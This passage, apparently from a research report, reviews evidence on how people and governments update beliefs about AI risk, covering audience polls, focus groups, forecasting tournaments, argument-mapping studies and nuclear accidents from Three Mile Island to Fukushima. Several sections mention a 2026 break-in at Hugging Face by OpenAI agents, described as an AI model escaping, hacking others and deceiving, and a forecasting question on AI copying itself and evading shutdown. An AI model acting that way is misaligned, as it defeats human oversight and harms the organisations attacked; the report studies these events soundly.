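Only a few studies, all recent, have measured people's beliefs before and after they hear about AI risk. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled the audience of a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing for a halt to frontier AI development, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average rose from about 51% to 57%.

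| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | −4 |

Familiarity had no significant relationship with the estimates beforehand. After an hour of shared argument, the people who knew less gave higher estimates than those who knew more. We would expect this if newcomers held their opinions more loosely, like the official who gave the report half the weight. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the experts had already heard most of the arguments and taken them into account. Only two of the ten experts changed their estimates at all.

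The study had no comparison group, and a co-author was trying to persuade the audience. The audience was also unusually worried to begin with, as 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Some may have raised their estimates to please the speaker, although the poll was anonymous.

The Harvard audience heard arguments rather than news of an accident. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which American liberals and conservatives reacted to messages about AI. In July, the messages cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in. It reported that many participants were horrified and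 that the account had a "sizable persuasive effect".

This is the closest thing to evidence that an AI accident narrowed a gap between groups, but it is weak. Engagious, a message-testing firm, published no figures for the effect and changed other parts of the script between rounds. Its account described an AI model escaping, hacking others and engaging in deception, which favours the inherent-risk hypothesis. Engagious reports no test of the rival account, in which people set the AI a task with faulty reward functions. An experiment could vary only the wording, as *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) does for language that describes AI systems as if they were people.

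Most participants in August had not heard of the break-in before they joined the focus group, although it had been public for a month. Every model in the earlier sections assumes that both parties see the accident, but much of one country's public had missed this one. Participants in the July round supported specific rules, such as requiring AI labs to report incidents, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. People may therefore agree on policy more easily than on the danger.

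American liberals and conservatives are not a good stand-in for rival states on AI. A survey of 2,519 American adults in October 2025 by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that AI was not a polarized issue. Countries differ much more. Semafor's *China's trust of AI is higher than the US'* (2025) reports a poll by the public relations firm Edelman in which 54% of people in China and 17% in the United States said they embraced greater use of AI.

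A search found no experiment that gave Americans and Chinese people the same account of an AI accident, though one may exist. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) provides something close to the Chinese half of such an experiment. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each spent 40 seconds reading a mock post about an AI risk on the Chinese social media site Weibo. Each post appeared to come from one of six sources, including scientists, governments and AI companies, and participants rated their trust in AI before and after reading it. Showing translated posts to Americans would reveal whether the two publics respond differently to the same warning, and whether any difference depends on the source.

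### From volunteers to governments

Random assignment lets researchers attribute a change in belief to the evidence, because the comparison group shows what people would have thought without it. In these experiments, though, the experimenter chose the evidence, participants had to read it, and researchers measured their beliefs within minutes or days. A ministry decides which reports to read, argues over them internally and may have staked its budget or reputation on an earlier conclusion. The policy professionals Coppock studied are the closest match to ministry officials, and their views moved about as much as those of the online sample, but they answered privately and were asked about a tax proposal.

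Coppock collected opinion polls, which cover longer periods than experiments. Between 2001 and 2017, support for same-sex marriage rose by about 30 percentage points among Democrats and 19 among Republicans, so both parties moved in the same direction but the gap between them grew. On abortion, they held almost identical average views in the 1970s and 1980s and have since moved in opposite directions. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, approval of President George W. Bush rose from 30% to 81% among Democrats and from 88% to 98% among Republicans. The gap fell from 58 points to 17, although the odds of approval rose by broadly similar factors in both groups, about 10 among Democrats and 7 among Republicans.

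The rally after September 11 suggests that one large shock can do what many small messages do not, at least for approval of a leader. But polls have no comparison group, and some of the divergence on abortion may come from voters switching to the party that shares their view rather than changing their minds. Studies of governments also lack a comparison group, since nobody can rerun 2026 without the Hugging Face break-in, so the evidence has to come from what particular people and countries concluded before and after the same events.

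## Forecasting panels and expert studies of disagreement about AI risk

Most of the experiments above measured opinions within about an hour. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has had people who disagree about AI discuss it for weeks or months and recorded how much their estimates changed.

### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran for four months in 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it had 169 participants. About half were specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons, climate and disease, and half were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. Participants earned credit for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The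 Extinction Tournament*, the organisers expected the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill to produce agreement, but this did not happen in most categories of risk.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much, although they often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years. The two governments that doubted what accident findings meant ended up in much the same position.

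Readers of the results had other explanations. Some thought that many participants had not seen the arguments about AI before, and that a few months of discussion, split among dozens of other questions, was too little time to absorb them. One participant noticed nobody with much expertise in machine learning, and another reported that discussion within teams dwindled as the tournament went on.

### Eight weeks of argument

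In April and May 2023, the institute ran a smaller study to answer these objections. Rosenberg and colleagues chose 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasoning well. They also recruited 11 people whom they expected to put the risk above 10%, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

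Each participant estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy at a tiny fraction of its present size, for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum and held video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's view.

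| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Average at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Average at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |

The median concerned participant's odds were about 330 times the median sceptic's at the start and about 210 times at the end. The discussion may have contributed little to this modest narrowing. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that policymakers and the public were starting to give AI risk. Some sceptics raised their estimates and others lowered them, and their median rose while their average fell.

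Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. In a final survey, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did. Concerned participants knew, for instance, that sceptics doubted long chains of theory without real examples and thought that killing every human would be very hard. But some participants still felt misunderstood, and summarising an argument is easier than seeing why somebody finds it convincing.

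### What would change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked what evidence would bring the groups closer to agreement. Participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible *cruxes*, questions whose answers, usually by 2030, might change someone's estimate of the risk. For the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high the long-run risk would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated what each person's risk estimate would have to be if it did not happen. The table shows the medians for four of these questions. Each median may come from a different person, so the numbers in a row may not satisfy Bayes' rule exactly.

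| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Concerned group's risk estimate if it happens / if not | Sceptics' risk estimate if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1.0% / 0.1% |
| AI causes two disasters, with a rising number of deaths | 5% | 0.25% | 17% / 23.4% | 1.3% / 0.1% |
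| Leading safety researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| A question labelled "Cyberattacks" | 20% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

The two disasters are close to what people mean by a warning shot. They would multiply the median sceptic's odds by about 13, which makes them much stronger evidence than the alarming findings in the running example. The sceptic would still put the risk at only 1.3%, because the starting figure was so low. The concerned group's median fell to 17% in the version that participants considered for about an hour, but rose to 37% in a ten-minute version. Some of those who lowered their estimates may have expected a disaster to prompt governments to act in time.

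The crux that brought the groups closest together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find the abilities in the first row. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the answers of Blake, a sceptic who put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant who put it at 22.9% (both names are aliases).

| Result by the end of 2030 | Blake's estimate | Yael's estimate | Gap in percentage points |
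|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Evaluators do not find them | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

An alarming result would therefore widen this gap from 22.7 to 30.3 points. The gap would narrow only if the evaluators found nothing, which would make Yael less worried.

Whether Yael and Blake should expect the gap between them to narrow depends on whose probabilities we use. Yael gives the alarming result a 31.5% chance, which makes the average future gap 22.7 points, the same as now. Blake gives it 15%, which makes the average 20.9, so he expects Yael to come partway towards him. Rosenberg and colleagues pool the two probabilities to get about 22% and report that the crux would remove about 5% of the disagreement. They measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, but the plain average gap using the pooled probability is 21.7 points, a similar reduction of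 a little under 5%.

Arithmetic partly explains these small effects. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later raise that estimate to 1%, because their possible future estimates must average out to their current one. A confident sceptic must therefore expect most evidence to barely change their estimate. The researchers also asked about one event at a time, and several surprises together might change people's estimates more than these figures suggest.

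On one question, the participants disagreed about whether the evidence would point towards or away from catastrophe. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, ten of the 22 would think catastrophe more likely, eight less likely, and four would not change their estimate. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was coming. Both groups were split on this. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, this kind of doubt about which way evidence points causes lasting disagreement.

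Each group also trusted its own kind of expert. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, sceptics expected to learn most from whether superforecasters would change their minds, and the concerned group from whether leading safety researchers would. The median sceptic would ignore the safety researchers, even though a fall in the researchers' risk estimates would support the sceptic's own position. Rosenberg and colleagues think people treat a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of surprising new information. This is reasonable, but it leaves the groups with few shared authorities.

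The groups were closer on slower and broader dangers. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that at least one of a set of very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in human well-being, would occur within the next thousand years, and the median sceptic gave 30%. Both groups expected AI to outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. Much of the disagreement is therefore about speed, and progress in AI should provide evidence about that well before 2100.

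### Whether accurate forecasters are more worried

Checking whose forecasts have been more accurate so far might help settle the disagreement. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, outcomes were known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters had underestimated it more.

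| AI result | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists gave each result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the specialists' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. The true figure must be much lower, because the same general advance in AI probably contributed to all four.

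The experts' advantage did not extend to other subjects. They had also expected faster progress than superforecasters in two green technologies, but there their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $3.50 from experts and $4.50 from superforecasters. The experts may expect technology in general to move quickly, which happened to be right for AI. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group did better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

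People's accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the various long-term risks, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. With only 38 questions, many of them about unlikely events that did not happen, the test could easily have missed a modest relationship. Still, a government can't yet use these track records to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to believe. The institute will be able to repeat the comparison when more questions resolve in 2030.

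Several sceptics in the 2023 study gave slow progress as a reason for expecting little danger before 2100. If progress is faster than they expected, their risk estimates should rise, unless they have other reasons for confidence.

### The expert panel in 2026

The institute now surveys a standing panel that includes computer scientists, economists, people who work on AI policy and superforecasters, and it puts the same questions to members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the first three surveys after the panel's launch in June 2025. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

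The eighth survey took place in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In 2022, superforecasters had expected slower progress than experts, with a median year of 2035 for an AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 2030 for experts. The people and questions differ, so this is only loose evidence of convergence, and it concerns the arrival of AGI rather than its danger.

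Panelists who agree may also all be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says of an earlier survey that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In the tournament, superforecasters and specialists both underestimated progress.

Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out a different kind of problem in the panel's first results. One question asked about slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and the panelists' own later judgements were to decide the answer. Respondents were therefore predicting what other panelists would say rather than giving their own probability that a scenario would come true. The institute revised its report and the post. The 2026 question about AGI also depends on future agreement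 among panelists, so its forecasts reflect expectations about opinion as well as technology.

The 2026 survey finished before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and a search found no panel that had asked the same people about AI risk before and after the break-in. The closest evidence is *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published after the break-in by a group that forecasts when AI will automate coding. Its forecast dates had moved only slightly earlier. This is weak evidence that the break-in persuaded nobody, because it might change people's view of how dangerous AI is without changing their view of when AI will be able to replace programmers. The June survey repeated, for the first time, a question from the panel's first wave about AI's effect on society by 2040. If the institute asks it again, it can compare the new answers with ones from shortly before the break-in.

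### Where the arguments part

The institute's studies measure how far people disagree. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) look for the points where people's arguments diverge. They used language models to extract arguments about AI risk from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. Each argument has a conclusion and supporting premises, which may be claims about present facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or value judgements. The models also supplied premises that a conclusion needed but the speaker had not stated. The first version of the paper appeared in December 2025, and the figures here come from the version of 29 September 2026.

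On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. Pairing every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one gives 9,222 pairs, of which they removed 40 because both conclusions came from the same speaker. The models judged 7,526 of the remaining 9,182 pairs contradictory, meaning that one person could not hold both conclusions. The models then listed the premises on which the two arguments in each of these pairs clashed and identified the *roots*, the clashes that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

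When a debate contains many factual claims, some factual disagreements will arise by chance. Koçak and colleagues therefore compared each type of premise's share of the roots of the disagreement with its share of all the premises in the two arguments.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of premises (base rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
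| Present fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The excess is 11.5 percentage points for causal premises (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 16.9) and 15.0 for forecasts (11.1 to 19.0). The intervals allow for the same conclusion appearing in many pairs.

The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks that many good AI systems could contain a bad one. Yampolskiy thinks that a single failure could be final. Seeing engineers repair software faults would therefore reassure LeCun, but it might not weaken Yampolskiy's argument.

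This supports the idea that different theories of how AI fails divide people who accept the same facts, as they divided the two governments that were each certain of different percentages. It doesn't show that the theories cause the disagreement. People who already feel optimistic may choose a causal story that suits them, and Koçak and colleagues say they are not explaining why speakers make the arguments they do. Their scheme also counts any claim that one thing leads to another as a causal premise, and such a claim doesn't include the probability for each possible accident that the models in the earlier sections need.

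The method has other weaknesses. Two reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but language models classified which clashes counted as roots. Most of the paired speakers never answered each other, and some spoke years apart. A guest in 2018 and a guest in 2026 may make different forecasts because the later guest had seen eight more years of AI progress. Guests on one podcast are also not a representative sample of experts, and they are even less representative of officials.

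Koçak and colleagues are hopeful about this pattern because research and critical tests can narrow causal disagreements and new evidence can change forecasts, whereas disputes over values require negotiation. The 2023 results suggest that narrowing these disagreements may take a long time. For the median participant in each group, the most useful question that would be answered by 2030 provided only 5% to 10% as much information as learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. The other debates that Koçak and colleagues studied involve different kinds of disagreement. Arguments about AI and jobs are mostly about forecasts, while those about AI companions seem to be partly about what counts as a real relationship, although the sample for AI companions is too small to be sure.

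### What panels can show about governments

The 2023 study is fairly good evidence that people can understand each other, work hard and still disagree widely. Officials have more at stake, so there is little reason to expect talks alone to bring them closer to agreement. But the researchers chose participants from opposite ends of the range of opinion. Governments also include people with moderate views, who may be easier to persuade and may hold the deciding vote.

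Comparing only two camps also hides other positions. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, discuss researchers who work mainly on present harms such as discrimination. According to the stereotype they examine, these researchers think AI is very unlikely to escape human control and hold developers responsible for the harm their systems do. This view is close to the operator-error hypothesis, but it does not lead to complacency. Bristow and colleagues argue that these researchers and those who worry about extinction support many of the same rules, but they also find differences in values, which a study of probability estimates alone would miss.

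The sceptics in 2023 often took the risk seriously despite giving it a low probability. One said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. Two governments could likewise agree on precautions without agreeing on a probability, provided neither thought the precautions mainly served its rival.

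None of these studies groups its participants by country, and none shows how people respond to an actual accident. The conditional forecasts record only what participants expected to conclude. Governments also have sources that panelists lack, such as intelligence reports, and reasons to conceal what they believe. A joint panel might still be useful to two governments, because in the tournament the median of many forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Each government would probably have to nominate some of the members, since each group in the 2023 study discounted the other's experts.

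The Forecasting Research Institute could also test the conditional forecasts directly. Its online archive of the 2023 study's data and code, *adversarial-collab*, lists each participant under an alias, with what they expected to think after each event. Now that AI agents have broken into a real company, the institute could ask the same 22 people again and check whether their views changed as much as they had predicted.

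## How states read Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

Forecasting panels record what people expect to conclude from an accident, but governments have had to interpret real accidents at nuclear plants. In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, though very little radiation escaped. In April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and spread radioactive material over much of Europe. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Each time, officials elsewhere had to judge how much the accident revealed about their own reactors.

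A state's actions after an accident are a poor guide to its beliefs. It may keep running a type of reactor it thinks is dangerous because it needs the electricity, or close one it thinks is safe because an election is near. Speeches and newspapers are not much better. Notes of private meetings are more informative, and so are repairs that a government pays for but doesn't publicize.

### Three Mile Island as Moscow saw it

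Soviet newspapers reported Three Mile Island within two days, and the Soviet nuclear programme kept growing. According to *Esoteric Policy Debate* (1985), a study of Soviet and East German arguments about nuclear safety, the five-year plan for 1981–85 aimed to raise nuclear power from about 5% of Soviet generating capacity to 14%. The nuclear industry in many Western countries faced political and economic obstacles at the time.

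Soviet officials were confident in public. In 1984 Gleb Spiridonov, an analyst for the state news agency Novosti, wrote that experience had proved it possible to guarantee the "complete safety" of nuclear power stations (quoted in The Spectator, 1986). A Soviet text from February 1986, reproduced in *Peace and Plenty in Pripyat* (Seventeen Moments in Soviet History), put the odds of a meltdown at one in 10,000 years.

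Soviet engineers seem to have taken Three Mile Island more seriously. American scientists who followed the Soviet industry told the Los Angeles Times (*Moscow Rated Damaged Plant Among Safest*) that the accident had persuaded the Soviets to enclose new plants in containment structures, the steel and concrete shells that hold radiation in if a reactor fails. The decision came too late for Chernobyl. INSAG, the International Atomic Energy Agency's panel of safety experts, noted in its *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986, known as INSAG-1) that designers of the Chernobyl type of reactor had made many improvements after reviewing accidents such as Three Mile Island.

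These changes cost money, so they are better evidence of belief than Novosti's assurances. They suggest that Soviet engineers took the accident as a warning about equipment. The Americans had also drawn lessons about people, and the Soviet response to those was weaker. In his foreword to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, the agency's director general listed lessons the Soviet Union had not acted on, including studying operating experience systematically, training operators better and paying attention to how people and machines work together.

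One prominent Soviet engineer did express doubts in public. About six months after Three Mile Island, Nikolai Dollezhal, a designer of the reactor type used at Chernobyl, published an article with the economist Yuri Koryakin in the Communist Party journal *Kommunist*. They warned that nuclear plants used a great deal of land and water and that their waste was difficult to store. The accident may have had little to do with the article, since Dollezhal had been writing about the ecological problems of nuclear power since at least 1977. In July 1986, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev reminded the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, of the article and said that "they gagged Academician Dollezhal", according to his aide Anatoly Chernyaev (1986) in *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl*. A foreign observer in the early 1980s would therefore have seen more agreement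 among Soviet experts than there was.

### A reactor unlike other reactors

Chernobyl's reactor was an RBMK, a type that only the Soviet Union built. A reactor's chain reaction depends on neutrons, and the cooling water in an RBMK absorbs some of them. When that water boils into steam, more neutrons remain and the reaction can speed up, which boils more water. Operators slow the reaction by lowering control rods into the core, but RBMK rods had graphite sections attached. As a rod moved down from its highest position, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which briefly raised the power there. In some conditions, an emergency shutdown could therefore cause a power surge.

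After Chernobyl, Western industry immediately stressed how its reactors differed from the Soviet one. News-agency copy from 30 April 1986, preserved in SAILDART (1986), an archive of old computer files, quotes an American industry representative named Walske as saying, "My opinion is it couldn't happen here." He pointed out that American power reactors had containment domes and the Soviet one did not. The European Nuclear Society still notes that some of the RBMK's features would have kept it from being licensed elsewhere. Opponents of nuclear power replied in 1986 that Three Mile Island had shown that modern American plants with domes could have serious accidents too.

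Moscow replied in kind. The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets* reports that the state news agency Tass ran stories about Hiroshima, the 1984 chemical disaster at an American company's plant in Bhopal, and problems at American and British nuclear plants. Tass said Three Mile Island had caused "a serious leakage of radioactivity", while Soviet media called Chernobyl a "breakdown".

The safety researchers Cook and Woods named this way of dismissing accidents in the title of their paper, *Distancing Through Differencing*. People reviewing an accident focus on real or imagined differences between the place and people involved and their own, and so decide that it has little to teach them. Cook and Woods studied a chemical fire that broke out during maintenance on a clean-room machine in a large high-technology factory. Safety systems put the fire out by shutting off the flow of chemicals. The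 company was effective by almost any standard, but its managers, safety officers and workers all took a narrow view of the fire, which should have been a warning to them.

Some differences between countries' reactors are real, though, and a government that ignored them would learn the wrong thing from accidents abroad. Suppose a government puts the probability that its own reactors are dangerous at 0.1. If foreign reactors are comparable, the probability of a severe accident abroad is 0.20 if its own reactors are dangerous and 0.01 if they are not. If foreign reactors are not comparable, the probability is 0.10 either way. Then a severe accident happens abroad.

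| Chance that foreign reactors are comparable, before the accident | Probability that its own reactors are dangerous, after the accident | Chance that foreign reactors are comparable, after the accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.69 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

The last column shows why distancing is so hard to distinguish from careful reasoning. A government that trusts its own reactors should take a foreign accident partly as a sign that foreign reactors are different, so the next foreign accident will change its views even less. The distrustful government in the earlier example reasoned the same way when it took an alarm partly as a sign that the reporter was biased.

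A government can learn more from a foreign accident by checking whether it has the same weakness at home. The Los Angeles Times' *Another Chernobyl 'Not Possible,' Soviets Assert* reports that, according to Soviet officials, Chernobyl's operators had had little chance to practise on computerized simulators. American officials noted that their own operators had also spent little time on simulators before Three Mile Island. They would have missed that similarity if they had looked only at Chernobyl's lack of a containment dome.

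Soviet organisations also failed to learn from accidents at their own RBMKs. An accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975 and a fuel failure at another Chernobyl reactor in 1982 had exposed major weaknesses, but Chernobyl's staff did not know what had caused the Leningrad accident. In 1983, engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered that inserting the control rods could raise the reactor's power. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants and promised to correct the problem, but did not. The IAEA panel found that people apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never arise. Differences in reactor type cannot explain this failure to learn, because all the reactors were RBMKs.

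### How the blame moved from operators to design

On 3 July 1986, Boris Shcherbina, a deputy head of the Soviet government, reported to the Politburo on the causes of the Chernobyl accident. *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986* (1986), the National Security Archive's translation of the top-secret notes, records that he called staff mistakes the key cause but also listed serious flaws in the reactor. Steam affected its power twice as strongly as the designers had projected, and the control rods could increase the power as they began to enter the core. Experts had warned him that an international inspection would lead other countries to "ostracize" the reactor.

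He recommended that the country start no more RBMK stations but finish six units already under construction. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), the existing RBMKs produced just over half of Soviet nuclear electricity. The leadership had heard that the reactors were potentially dangerous but kept using them with modifications, some of which it knew would make them less economical. Anyone who inferred the leaders' beliefs from this policy would have concluded that they thought the design was sound.

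Their public account was simpler. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), the Politburo announced later in July that plant workers had caused the accident through "a series of gross breaches" of the operating rules. In August, a Soviet delegation explained the accident to more than 500 experts from 62 countries at a meeting in Vienna. The delegation conceded that the reactor design was prone to power surges when steam formed, but did not reveal the problem with the rods. Its written report blamed an "extremely improbable combination" of violations by the staff.

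Calling the accident improbable was a way to keep the old estimate of safety. RBMKs, the type of reactor at Chernobyl, had run for about 100 reactor-years. If the chance of a meltdown was one in 10,000 per reactor-year, there was a 1% chance of at least one by then. If it was one in 100, the chance was 63%. Chernobyl therefore favoured the higher rate by about 64 to 1, unless the operators' violations were so unusual that the accident revealed little about reactors run properly.

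INSAG wrote its first report in the week after the Vienna meeting. It found the Soviet explanation plausible and placed the root cause in the "human element", but cautioned that it would be surprising if every detail proved correct. This account suited both the Soviet Union and the West. The Soviet Union could keep its other RBMKs, and Western nuclear spokesmen, according to Nuclear Engineering International, endorsed the emphasis on human error while assuring the public that their own reactors were different.

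Doubts about the account began when analysts elsewhere tried to reproduce the explosion from the Soviet data. Some found that the steam effect alone could not easily produce the published surge in power, so they proposed that the control rods had contributed. Soviet experts acknowledged the rod effect at a conference in 1987. Two Soviet committees later re-examined the accident, and INSAG used their reports to revise its account in 1992.

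| Charge against the operators | INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Running the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat | Safety procedures forbade it | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| Switching off the emergency cooling system | A violation | The chief engineer could approve it and did; it did not affect the accident |
| Letting the power fall to 30 megawatts | An operator's error | Recent reports suggested no operator error as such |
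| Blocking the automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | A crucial violation; the shutdown would have saved the reactor | Procedures required it at low power; the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| Leaving too little control-rod capacity in the core | A violation | Still a violation, but the operator probably did not know the figure |

The IAEA panel explained the last row partly by the layout of the plant. The computer that calculated the reserve of control-rod capacity was about 50 metres from the control console and took 10 to 15 minutes to run the calculation. The operators also thought the minimum reserve existed to keep the power evenly spread, and did not know that falling below it made the reactor less stable.

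INSAG still considered the operators' critical actions "most ill judged", particularly changing the test on the spot when the reactor was in an unexpected state. But it now gave more weight to the design, and it blamed a poor safety culture throughout the Soviet organisations that designed, ran and regulated reactors. Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer in charge of the test, disputed even the revised version in Nuclear Engineering International, where he rejected the claim that a high flow of coolant had caused boiling at the bottom of the core. He had his own reputation to defend, but INSAG had already accepted that several of the original charges were wrong.

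If the two governments in the running example had investigated Chernobyl, neither hypothesis would have fitted well. The reactor's design made the operators' mistakes disastrous, but without those mistakes the reactor might have kept running for years. The quickest agreement, reached at Vienna in 1986, was also the less accurate one, because everyone there was working from evidence that one party had selected.

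### Fukushima

Rich countries found it harder to treat Fukushima as a special case. Its reactors had an American design, and Japan had a reputation for careful engineering. The German chancellor, Angela Merkel, told parliament in June 2011 that the accident had changed her view of nuclear power because even a high-technology country had failed to control the risk.

In autumn 2010, Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of Germany's 17 reactors by an average of 12 years. Within days of the Fukushima accident the following March, it ordered the oldest ones to shut for three months. The accident had not revealed a new fault in German plants, and in May Germany's Reactor Safety Commission reported that they were more robust than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power. But Merkel said she now judged the remaining risk differently, and that summer parliament voted to close all 17 reactors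 by the end of 2022. The last three shut in April 2023.

Elections offer another explanation. Sixteen days after the tsunami, Angela Merkel's party lost Baden-Württemberg, a state it had governed for 58 years, to a Green-led coalition. Shortly before the vote, the press obtained minutes of a meeting at the BDI, the German industry federation, at which the economy minister, Rainer Brüderle, appeared to link the temporary reactor shutdown to the coming elections. The minutes are the same kind of evidence as the Politburo notes, but weaker, because the federation said they misreported him.

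Other states saw the same accident and kept nuclear power.

| State | What officials concluded | What the state did | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Domestic plants were more robust than Fukushima, but the remaining risk was too high | Closed eight reactors in 2011 and the rest by 2023 | State elections and a strong anti-nuclear movement |
| Britain | The chief nuclear inspector saw no reason to curtail operations | Kept its reactors and its plans for new ones | Ageing power stations and climate targets |
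| China | Plants needed safety checks and stricter standards | Stopped approving new plants in March 2011, then resumed in October 2012 at coastal sites | Fast-growing demand and pollution from coal |
| Japan | A parliamentary inquiry called the disaster man-made and criticised ties between regulators and industry | Shut every reactor by 2012, then restarted some under a new regulator | The cost of imported fuel |

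Britain's inspector could point to a real difference from Japan, since Britain does not face tsunamis as large as the one that hit Fukushima. In the English version of the Japanese inquiry's report, the inquiry's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident "Made in Japan" and traced it to features of Japanese culture. Officials in other countries could take that as another reason to feel safe and to look less closely at their own regulators.

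Public opinion moved in the same direction in many places, but by different amounts. In the weeks after the Fukushima accident, the polling network WIN-Gallup International asked more than 34,000 people in 47 countries for their current view of nuclear power and their view before the accident. Support had fallen from 57% to 49% overall and from 62% to 39% in Japan. These figures depend on people remembering their old opinions correctly, a weakness shared by the 1979 experiment on capital punishment.

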